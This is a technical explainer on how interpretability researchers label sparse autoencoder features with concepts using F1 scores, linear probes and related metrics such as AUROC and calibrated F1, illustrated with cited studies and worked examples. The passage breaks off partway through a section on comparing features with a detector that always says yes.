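# Labelling sparse autoencoder features with concepts: F1 scoring and linear probes

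## What it means to label a feature with a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model or an image classifier. It breaks that activity into thousands or millions of units, known as features or latents, each of which is inactive on most inputs and fires on a few. The inputs that fire a feature often have something recognisable in common, such as baseball or legal language, but the SAE identifies each feature only by a number. Labelling a feature means pairing it with a concept, which is a property that people can mark in data.

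When people have already marked which examples contain a concept, there are two main ways to match features to it. Relevance-based labelling scores every feature by how well its firing agrees with the marks, usually with the F1 score. Probing-based labelling trains a simple classifier for the concept, then either picks the features with the largest weights or uses the classifier itself as the detector instead of the features. The two approaches can pick different features, and the literature has no settled terms for them.

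### Activations and why neurons are hard to name

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input (a word fragment called a token, or a patch of an image). Later layers compute on these vectors, so anything about the input that affects the output has to pass through them.

Some neurons, the individual entries of the vector, match a clean concept, but in language models most seem not to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. No single name fits it, and we can infer little about the input from knowing that it fired.

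The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because when one property is present, its neighbours also appear to be weakly present. This seldom matters when the properties are rare, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

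Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without it. The example has one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

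### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

If concepts lie along directions and not along neurons, the task is to find the directions. An SAE does this with two equations. Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ features, with $m$ much larger than $n$. Then

$$z_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \, d_i$$

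The first equation is the encoder. Each feature $i$ has an encoder direction $e_i$. The SAE takes the dot product of $e_i$ with the activation, adds a bias $b_i$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that turns low values into zero. The result $z_i$ is the feature's strength on this input, and the feature fires when $z_i$ is above zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each feature also has a decoder direction $d_i$. To rebuild the activation, the SAE multiplies the decoder direction of each feature that fired by that feature's strength, sums the results, and adds a constant vector $c$.

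Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce both the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and a penalty on how many features fire or how strongly they fire. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating it into distinct features. Too large a penalty makes the reconstruction lose information.

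Each SAE feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. They take the decoder direction as the better picture of what a feature represents, because a good detector has to discount whatever overlaps with its target, and its direction therefore partly reflects those other things. They also describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. In this view, the detectors already exist, and labelling them means finding out what each one detects.

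An SAE captures only part of the information in a model's activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. No feature captures the information in the remainder, but a classifier trained directly on the activations can still use it, which matters when comparing the two.

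### Two sources of names

The training objective doesn't refer to concepts, so the features of a trained SAE have index numbers but no labels. For example, someone had to read the text that activated feature 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE to discover that it tracks the Golden Gate Bridge. Good reconstruction doesn't ensure that a feature matches a nameable concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, stress that nothing guarantees a match between features and the concepts people find meaningful. A concept may be spread over several narrow features, or a general feature may miss the cases that a more specific one covers. Some concepts have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

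Language models write most of the feature labels in use. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to inspect one by one. The research group EleutherAI described the standard method in July 2024. Researchers collect passages that fire the feature, mark the tokens where it fires, and ask a language model for a short description of what the passages share. They then give a model the description and a mix of firing and non-firing passages, and check whether it can tell them apart. EleutherAI put the cost of describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300 with an open model. A newer variant uses only the feature's vector. Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, reports that a model built to put activations into words can sometimes give a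 reasonable description from it.

These descriptions are easy to produce and can name things nobody thought to look for. They can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see, and a common fault is that they are too broad. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If the sampled text never has "Tom" anywhere else, the description will be "Tom", and the check will give it a perfect score. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this example. It also used language models to turn some of its descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with where the features actually fired. Roughly half of the descriptions were near perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. This was an informal check on a subset of features, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

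In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested features of the Gemma 3 language model whose descriptions named a topic or meaning, and which fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The features failed to fire on the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as on an English rewording. Karne notes that this gap is an upper bound, since he chose features that fired on both English and Russian. But nothing in the descriptions indicated that the features would fail more often in Serbian.

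With annotated data, people choose the concept first and then search for a feature that fits it. Jørgensen and Hansen, for instance, used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users attach tags such as "baseball" to their own posts, and looked for the features whose firing best matched each tag. Anyone with the same data can recompute the match, which is worse when a feature fails to fire on posts that have the tag. The drawback, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, is that a fixed list of concepts can miss new representations a model has formed. F1 scoring and linear probes both have this limit because they start from annotated data.

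### The vocabulary of annotated data

An annotated dataset is a collection of examples, each marked for whether the concept is present. The examples without the concept matter as much as those with it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows why with the concept "politician". A detector for politics in general will look like a detector for politicians if every counterexample is the name of someone who isn't a politician, and a detector for people will look like one if the counterexamples are random words.

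Prevalence is the share of examples that carry the concept. Say that 100 posts out of 10,000 are about baseball, a prevalence of 1 per cent. A feature fires on 120 posts, and 80 of those are about baseball. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 80/120, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of baseball posts on which it fires, is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

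$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \cdot 0.67 \cdot 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so excellent recall cannot make up for poor precision. Plain accuracy would be useless here, since a feature that never fires would be correct on 99 per cent of the posts.

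Precision and recall are also informative separately. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that the detector is polysemantic or responds to something more general than the concept. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns when the concept is French text.

F1 requires a threshold on the feature's activation to turn it into a yes-or-no prediction. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Changing the proportion of positive examples changes F1 but not the expected AUROC.

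A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train to predict the concept from an activation. It assigns a weight to each entry of $x$, adds up the weighted entries, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{concept} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The probe's weight vector $w$ is a direction in the same space as an SAE's encoder directions, but it is fitted to the annotations. A probe can instead take the SAE's features as input, and a sparse probe can use at most $k$ of them.

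Both F1 scoring and linear probes can give misleading results by fitting noise, so researchers divide the data. They fit the probe's weights on a training set, make choices such as the threshold on a validation set, and measure the result on a test set not used for either step. F1 scoring trains nothing, but it also needs a separate test set because the top score among 16,000 features on a given set of examples is partly due to chance.

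*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) combines both methods in one ratio. For each annotated class of image region, it finds the single feature with the highest F1 and divides that score by a linear probe's, keeping only classes on which the probe scores above 0.6. A ratio near one means that a single feature identifies the class about as well as the probe does. A low ratio means that the class can be identified linearly, but no single feature does it nearly as well as the probe.

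### Where the two methods come from

Both methods are older than their use on SAEs. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to see how separable the classes become from one layer to the next.

A year later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched single units of image networks to concepts. They assembled a dataset of images in which annotators had outlined objects, parts and materials, mostly pixel by pixel. They counted a unit as firing wherever its value was in the top 0.5 per cent of its own values, and compared the firing area with each outlined area. Their score was intersection over union, which is the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers. If this score is $J$, then $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$, so both measures rank units in the same order. The threshold for a match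 was low, at 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08.

In one of their experiments, they randomly rotated a layer's activation space. The rotation preserves all the layer's information, so a linear classifier can do exactly as well after it as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. A linear probe can therefore detect a concept that scoring individual units would miss because no single unit represents it.

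Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used a linear classifier to represent a concept. A user collects examples of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images, then trains the classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. To test whether the concept matters for the class "zebra", they computed how the network's zebra score changes as the activation moves a little in that direction, and counted the zebra images for which the score rises. Because a random set of images also yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discarded concepts whose results were not consistent.

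Gurnee and colleagues combined the two lines of work for language models in 2023. They trained sparse probes on neurons for more than 100 properties of text, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With $k = 1$ the probe uses only one neuron, which makes it a method for labelling units. Some middle-layer neurons seemed dedicated to a context such as Python code, while many properties in early layers required a combination of polysemantic neurons. SAEs came into wide use soon afterwards and provided better units to label.

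### Detecting a concept and using it

A label such as "code error" can mean that the feature fires when the concept is present, or that the model uses the feature for that concept when it produces its output. Templeton and colleagues tested these separately for a feature that they gave roughly that name. They first showed that it fires on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They then forced it to a high value on correct code, and the model produced an error message.

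What activates a feature often differs from what the feature causes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features of two Gemma 2 models one score for tracking the input and another for influencing the output, and found that few features score high on both. Features that track the input tend to be in early layers, and those that influence the output tend to be in late layers. One late feature strongly promotes the word "hair" in the output, but the tokens that activate it most don't overlap with the words it promotes. Both scores rely on lists of individual tokens, so they may undervalue features for abstract concepts, but the split between early and late layers is large. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) similarly argues that a name taken from the passages that activate a feature most strongly can describe when the feature is active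 without describing what it causes.

F1 and probe accuracy both measure how well a concept can be detected. A high score shows a correlation, which, as Klotz and colleagues point out, can come from a background cue that happens to accompany the concept. Testing whether the feature follows the concept itself requires changing the concept in the input and measuring the feature's response, while testing whether the model uses the feature requires changing the feature and observing the output.

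## How a feature is scored against a concept

To score features against annotations, a researcher runs the model on the annotated examples, records when each feature fires, and counts how often the firing agrees with the annotations. The result depends on how the researcher reduces a text or image to one value per feature and where they set the threshold before counting, and on which pairs of feature and concept they keep afterwards.

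### One value per example

A language model computes an activation for every token, so a 300-token post gives 300 values for each feature. The tag "baseball" applies to the whole post, so the researcher has to pool the 300 values into one before comparing it with the tag.

Taking the maximum over tokens detects a concept even if it appears in only one word. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) pooled this way to relate the features of a protein-structure model to how tightly a protein binds a small molecule, since binding strength is a property of the whole complex. But one stray firing is enough to mark an example, and this is more likely in long texts. If a feature fires by mistake on one token in 1,000, independently each time, it will fire at least once by mistake in 5 per cent of 50-token posts and 39 per cent of 500-token posts.

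Jørgensen and Hansen instead measured the share of a post's $T$ tokens on which feature $i$ fires:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[z_{i,t} > 0]$$

They counted the feature as present when this share was above a threshold, and tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. A single stray firing barely changes the share. But even the lowest threshold requires the feature to fire on more than one token in 20, so a feature that responds only to the word "baseball" would rarely count as present in a long post about the sport. The share also doesn't reflect how strongly the feature fired.

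A feature's mean activation reflects both how widely and how strongly it fires. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, used a segmentation model to locate the patches that show an object, then scored an image generator's features by their mean activation over only those patches. This keeps the background from affecting the score.

Some studies don't need to pool activations. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) looked for features of broad concepts such as animals and countries. Their prompts stop just before the answer, as in "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is", and they read the features only at the last token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. They marked whether each amino acid lies in, for example, a zinc finger domain, so each activation had its own label. Klotz and colleagues had only one activation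 per image.

### From strength to yes or no

The simplest rule counts any activation above zero as firing. Klotz and colleagues used this rule and deliberately discarded information about activation strength. If a feature stands for one concept at low strength and another at high strength, they consider the concepts poorly separated and want the feature to score lower.

If a feature fires weakly on loosely related inputs and strongly on the right ones, a higher threshold makes it a better detector. Simon and Zou therefore tried five thresholds for each feature-concept pair (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and kept the one with the highest F1. To make the thresholds comparable across features, they first divided each feature's strength by its maximum over 50,000 proteins, so that every feature ran from 0 to 1. Migliorini and colleagues also rescaled features to that range and used thresholds 0.1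 apart.

Rescaling affects the score only because researchers try a short list of thresholds. It doesn't change the order of the examples, so it would make no difference if they tried every possible threshold. Suppose one unusual input drives a feature to 40 when it normally fires at around 4. After rescaling, its normal activations are near 0.1, below four of Simon and Zou's five thresholds. Appapogu and colleagues set nine thresholds at quantiles of each feature's activations, which a single extreme value hardly affects. Quantiles are less useful for rare features, though, because if a feature is inactive on 95 per cent of the examples, every quantile below the 95th percentile is zero.

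### Counting hits, false alarms and misses

With firing and annotation both in yes-or-no form, each pair of feature and concept needs three counts: hits (TP), where the feature fires and the concept is present; false alarms (FP), where it fires without the concept; and misses (FN), where the concept is present and the feature is silent. In these terms,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Only the hits need a separate count for each pair of feature and concept. The false alarms are the feature's total firings minus the hits, and the misses are the concept's total examples minus the hits. This makes it practical to score every feature against every concept. With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds, Simon and Zou had about 22 million possible scores for each layer.

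For example, three features might be scored on 1,000 posts, 40 of which are tagged "baseball". Each feature counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero.

| | Fires on | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 50 | 32 | 18 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Feature B | 500 | 40 | 460 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Feature C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

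Feature A is the best match, and B and C score low for different reasons. B fires on all 40 baseball posts but also on 460 others. It isn't firing at random, because a feature that fired on a random half of the posts would catch about 20 of the baseball posts, and all 40 less than once in a trillion tries. B seems to detect something broader, such as sport. C fires only on baseball posts but catches just a quarter of them, so it may respond to something narrower, such as umpiring decisions.

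These readings are guesses until someone reads the posts. As Jørgensen and Hansen note, a feature with lopsided scores may instead respond to something related in meaning. B could be responding to scores and statistics, which also appear in posts about elections. A researcher can check by reading a sample of B's 460 false alarms, or by scoring B against a "sports" tag if the dataset has one.

Simon and Zou found features broader than their concept among those that matched TonB-dependent receptors, a family of barrel-shaped proteins in bacterial membranes. One feature had an F1 of 0.998 and was specific to the family. Two others, with scores of 0.79 and 0.61, found the receptors reliably but also fired on other barrel-shaped proteins. An F1 of 0.79 could look like a good match on its own, because the score doesn't show whether precision or recall is low.

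Searching over thresholds can hide this kind of breadth. Suppose B fires more strongly on baseball than on other sports, and raising its threshold to half its maximum leaves 60 firings, 30 of them on baseball posts. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.75, and F1 is 0.60. B would look like a fair baseball feature, although it still fires weakly on hundreds of posts about other things. A label found this way applies only above the threshold that produced it, so researchers should report the threshold with the label.

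### Keeping pairs and scoring them again

Scores based on few positive examples are unreliable. With five baseball posts, one extra hit would raise recall by 20 percentage points. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped every tag with fewer than 50 posts, a limit they chose by tuning. *SPARC* (2025), a study of SAEs shared between image and text models, also required 50 positives, which reduced the number of labels in its image dataset from 601 to 432. The baseball tag in the example above has 40 posts and would fall below both limits. Simon and Zou kept a concept if it appeared in more than 10 separate protein regions or covered more than 1,500 amino acids.

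The next step is to choose which of the remaining pairs to report. A common rule is to keep those with an F1 above 0.5. Jørgensen and Hansen removed features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then ranked the pairs by a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is and kept the top 50.

The winning scores are partly luck, so researchers fix the feature and threshold and recompute the score on held-out examples. Simon and Zou chose feature-concept pairs on 25,000 proteins, tested them on another 25,000, and counted a pair only if its F1 was above 0.5 on both sets. How much the score falls depends on the amount of data. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) selected features on about 70,000 particle-detector events and tested them on about 60,000 others. One of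 their two main features had an AUROC of 0.91 on both sets, and the other went from 0.83 to 0.84. A larger drop would not be surprising with 40 positive examples.

The two sets also have to be independent. Neighbouring patches of one image look alike, so if some are in the selection set and others in the test set, the test is too easy. Baker split the data by image for this reason when training and testing classifiers on patches. Jørgensen and Hansen instead evaluated their chosen pairs by steering the model with each feature and checking whether the text it produced was about the tag.

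### Best feature for a concept, best concept for a feature

The table of scores has a row for every feature and a column for every concept. We can search down a column for the best feature for a concept, which Baker calls the concept-to-feature task, or along a row for the best concept for a feature, which Baker calls the feature-to-concept task.

Suppose 450 of the 1,000 posts have the tag "sports", and B fires on 430 of them, for an F1 of 0.91. A search by concept gives A for baseball and B for sports, and C doesn't appear. A search by feature gives baseball for A, sports for B, and baseball for C, though C's score is only 0.40. This search always returns a concept, however poor the fit, so it needs a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.5, C stays unlabelled.

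The two searches also produce different totals. In the best layer, Simon and Zou found 2,548 features with an F1 above 0.5 for at least one concept, and 143 of the 433 concepts tested had a match. The first total measures how much of the SAE has a label, and it rises when several features match one concept, as with the three barrel features. The second measures how much of the concept list the SAE covers. The choice of total also affects the comparison with the model's own neurons, which had at most 46 matches, covering 15 concepts. The SAE's advantage is about 55-fold by features and about 10-fold by concepts.

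Migliorini and colleagues report only how many concepts have a matching feature. In the better of their two layers, 29 per cent of the tested concepts had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 when they scored each token separately. Klotz and colleagues take the best F1 for each annotated attribute, such as a striped belly in photographs of birds, and average over attributes. One feature can be the best match for several attributes, so a high average doesn't imply that each attribute has its own feature. Jørgensen and Hansen's list of 50 pairs differs from both measures because it can include several features for one popular tag and none for another.

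### Other measures of relevance

F1 is the usual score but not the only one. Intersection over union, the measure from *Network Dissection*, uses the same three counts:

$$J = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Appapogu and colleagues selected SAE features with the Matthews correlation coefficient, and kept the top 16 for each concept. It also takes account of the true negatives, the examples where the feature is silent and the concept is absent. Of $N$ examples, let $N_f$ be the number on which the feature fires and $N_+$ the number with the concept. Then

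$$MCC = \frac{N \cdot TP - N_f N_+}{\sqrt{N_f \,(N - N_f)\, N_+ \,(N - N_+)}}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for a feature that fires at random, and negative for one that tends to fire when the concept is absent.

Several other measures work on the feature's strength directly, with no threshold. The simplest is the difference in mean activation between examples with the concept and examples without it:

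$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N_+} \sum_{n:\, y_n = 1} z_{i,n} \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-} \sum_{n:\, y_n = 0} z_{i,n}$$

Here $y_n$ is 1 if example $n$ has the concept, and $N_-$ is the number of examples without it. AUROC needs a rule for ties. Because SAE features are silent on most inputs, many of its comparisons between a positive and a negative example are ties at zero, and each tie counts as half:

$$AUROC_i = P(z_i^+ > z_i^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(z_i^+ = z_i^-)$$

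*SPARC* follows earlier work in fitting a logistic classifier that has the feature as its only input. The score is the classifier's average loss, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a number into a probability:

$$L_i = \min_{w,b} \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\, y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y) \log(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)) \,\big]$$

The feature with the lowest loss is the best match. This is a sparse probe with $k = 1$.

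Enrichment, one of the measures that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report, is how much more common the concept is among the examples that activate the feature most than in the whole dataset:

$$E_i = \frac{P(y = 1 \mid z_i \text{ in its top } 1\%)}{P(y = 1)}$$

The table below shows these measures for the three baseball features. Each feature's strength counts as 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, and enrichment is calculated over all of a feature's firings instead of the top 1 per cent.

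| Measure | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.40 | A, C, B |
| Intersection over union | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.25 | A, C, B |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.49 | A, C, B |
| One-input classifier loss (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.139 | 0.134 | A, C, B |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.63 | A, B, C |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.25 | A, B, C |
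| Enrichment | 16 | 2 | 25 | C, A, B |

One more measure, the share-of-activation score, depends on all the features at once. Baker takes it from SAeUron, an earlier method for removing concepts from image generators. Let $\mu_i(c)$ be the mean strength of feature $i$ on images of concept $c$, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ its mean on images of the other concepts. Then

$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

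up to a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a feature supplies 3 per cent of all activation on horses and 0.2 per cent on other objects, its score is 0.028. The divisions correct for concepts that produce more activation overall. The scores of all the features add up to zero, so if some features take a larger share on horses, others must take a smaller one. Baker computes the means inside the outlines of the objects, whereas SAeUron uses the whole image.

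### When the rankings disagree

AUROC and F1 disagree most about broad features and narrow ones. F1 doesn't depend on true negatives, so B's 460 false alarms against 40 hits give it a low score. AUROC counts false alarms as a fraction of all negatives, which can easily be small when the concept is rare. If we add 9,000 cooking posts on which none of the three features fires, every F1 score stays the same, but B's AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.98 and overtakes A's, which is now 0.90. AUROC changes because the added posts are easier negatives than the original ones. Adding more negatives of the same difficulty would leave it about the same.

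Narrow features score poorly on AUROC, however precise they are. If a feature never fires on a negative example, its AUROC is $(1 + \text{recall})/2$, which is 0.63 for C. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a real example in a model that processes signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. They were looking for features of "clean" events, in which almost none of the signal comes from noise-prone readings. Feature 946 fired on only 1.4 per cent of events. Clean events were 15 times as common in its top 1 per cent as in the whole dataset, about the same enrichment as for their best feature, number 640. But feature 946 had an AUROC of only 0.60, while feature 640, which fired ten times as often, had an AUROC of 0.91.

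A rare feature with high enrichment could be a precise detector for a subtype, but a ranking by AUROC or F1 would place it low. Feature 946 probably wasn't such a detector. Its AUROC fell to 0.51, close to chance, when the researchers compared clean events with other events of similar brightness, pulse count and direction. High enrichment is a reason to examine a rare feature more closely, but it isn't enough to label it.

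How strongly a feature fires affects the difference in means and the share of activation, but not F1 once the threshold is set. Suppose C fires at an average strength of 8 and A at 1. C's difference in means is 2.0 and A's is 0.78, so C ranks first even though it misses 30 of the 40 posts. Rescaling every feature to the same maximum reduces this effect. Whether this effect is a flaw depends on the purpose. Baker wants to add or remove objects in images, and a feature that supplies little of the activation probably gives little to remove, however well it detects the object.

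A feature can also have a large difference in means yet barely detect the concept. Of the candidates for clean events in the neutrino model, feature 973 had the largest difference in means, but its AUROC was only 0.56. It fired on 41 per cent of all events, and its average strength rose with the brightness of the event. Its strengths on single events overlapped so much that they barely separated bright events from dim ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found the same gap between averages and single events across the SAE. When they sorted events into ten bins by how much of the signal was noise-prone, the average strength of 194 features fell steadily from the cleanest bin to the noisiest, but only two features passed their tests as detectors of clean events.

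## Adjusting the score for rare concepts, coarse annotations and split features

A good feature can get a low F1 because its concept is rare, because the annotations cover far more than the feature responds to, or because the SAE splits the concept among several features. Researchers have adjusted the score to deal with each problem, but each adjustment introduces some new errors.

### How prevalence enters F1

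Suppose a feature fires on a share $r$ of the examples that have the concept (its recall) and on a share $q$ of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). If the concept has prevalence $p$ among $N$ examples, the three counts are

$$TP = Npr, \qquad FN = Np(1-r), \qquad FP = N(1-p)q$$

Putting these into the formula for F1 and dividing top and bottom by $Np$ gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + q\,\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

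A feature with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has an F1 of 0.92 if half of the examples have the concept, but 0.26 if 1 per cent do. The feature distinguishes examples with the concept from those without it equally well in both cases. But at 1 per cent there are 99 negatives for every positive, so a false-alarm rate of 0.05 produces about five false alarms per positive example.

This makes a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 stricter for rare concepts. The feature above would pass only for concepts with a prevalence over about 3 per cent. To pass at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent with the same recall, it would need a false-alarm rate below 0.17 per cent.

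The formula assumes that the false-alarm rate $q$ stays fixed as the prevalence $p$ changes. In the baseball example, adding the 9,000 cooking posts lowered both, so every F1 score stayed the same. The problem arises when the extra negatives are as hard as the old ones, or when a researcher compares a rare tag with a common one.

### Calibrated F1

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, met the same difficulty in fraud detection. A detector's precision-based score and the rate of fraud both fell over time, and nobody could tell from the score whether the detector had become worse. Their solution is to calculate what the score would be at a fixed reference prevalence $p_0$. Moving from $p$ to $p_0$ multiplies the number of negatives per positive by

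$$w = \frac{p\,(1-p_0)}{p_0\,(1-p)}$$

and should multiply the number of false alarms per hit by the same factor. Calibrated F1 therefore gives each false alarm the weight $w$:

$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN} = \frac{2r}{1 + r + q\,\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}}$$

The actual prevalence no longer appears in the formula. An older method achieved the same effect by discarding examples at random until the dataset had the desired prevalence, computing the score, and averaging over many repeats. Siblini and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the average of 1,000 such repeats on a set of credit card transactions, 0.17 per cent of which were fraudulent.

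They don't always consider the dependence on prevalence a flaw, since a rare class really is harder to pick out. Someone who wants to know how many of a feature's alerts will be wrong in practice needs the real prevalence. Calibration is for comparing scores across datasets, or here, across concepts.

The choice of $p_0$ can also change which feature scores highest, as with the three baseball features from the earlier example (the accurate A, the broad B and the narrow C).

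| Reference prevalence | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| 0.04 (the actual value) | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.40 | A, C, B |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.40 | C, A, B |

With a reference of 0.5, the order is the same as for AUROC. With a reference of 0.001, C ranks first because it has no false alarms, even though it misses 30 of the 40 posts. On four real datasets where under 1 per cent of examples were positive, Siblini and colleagues found that calibrated scores with a reference of 0.5 ranked classifiers more like AUROC than like the original scores. They advise keeping the reference $p_0$ close to the actual prevalence to preserve the character of F1.

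### Why Jørgensen and Hansen chose 0.001

Jørgensen and Hansen applied calibrated F1 to SAE features with a reference of 0.001. They chose this value by adjusting the settings by hand and repeating their steering test. A reference of 0.5 worked badly.

Their explanation is that people leave out relevant tags more often than they add irrelevant ones. Someone asking about PhD applications may mention Europe in passing without tagging the post "Europe", but few people would tag a baseball post "Formula 1". Some posts that do mention Europe will therefore count as false positives for a Europe feature.

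A low reference counts false alarms more, which raises the best threshold for the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fires. A passing topic should occupy a smaller share of the post than the main one, so with a high threshold the feature counts as present only in posts largely about its topic. Because the tags are more trustworthy on those posts, it may make sense to count false alarms more, even though unreliable tags seem like a reason to count them less. Jørgensen and Hansen present this as a hypothesis and support it with a simulation, not with a check of the tags themselves.

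In the simulation, a feature's strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 on negative examples and 2 on positive ones. At a reference of 0.5, the best threshold is about 0.8, and the feature fires on 88 per cent of the positives and 21 per cent of the negatives. At a reference of 0.001, the best threshold is about 3.1, and the feature fires on only 14 per cent of the positives and one negative in 1,000. Jørgensen and Hansen conclude that a low reference favours features that fire too rarely over those that fire too readily. That suits tags with many omissions, but it also favours narrow features like C, whose proper label may be a subtopic of the tag.

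Another part of the simulation used 10,000 examples and varied the number of positives. Below about 40 positives, calibrated F1 differed widely between samples. Calibration removes the effect of prevalence on the score, but not the noise from having few positives. This is the reason for the minimum of 50 posts per tag. Even with 50 posts, measured recall has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points if the feature's true recall is 0.8.

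The minimum number of posts may have mattered more than the calibration. In Jørgensen and Hansen's steering test, plain F1 gave poor results at first but did well in a later run. They suspect it improved because they raised the minimum from 20 posts to 50. They still prefer the calibrated version because plain F1 puts each tag on a different scale.

A low reference also makes the score depend on very few posts. For a tag on 100 of 10,000 posts, each false alarm has a weight of about 10 at $p_0 = 0.001$. If a feature catches 80 of the tagged posts, going from 5 false alarms to 10 lowers its plain F1 from 0.86 to 0.84, but its calibrated F1 from 0.69 to 0.57.

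### Beating a detector that always says yes

Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, left F1 as it was and moved the cut-off instead. They compared each feature with a detector that marks every example as positive. Such a detector has $r = q = 1$, and the formula for F1 becomes

$$F_{1,\text{yes}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

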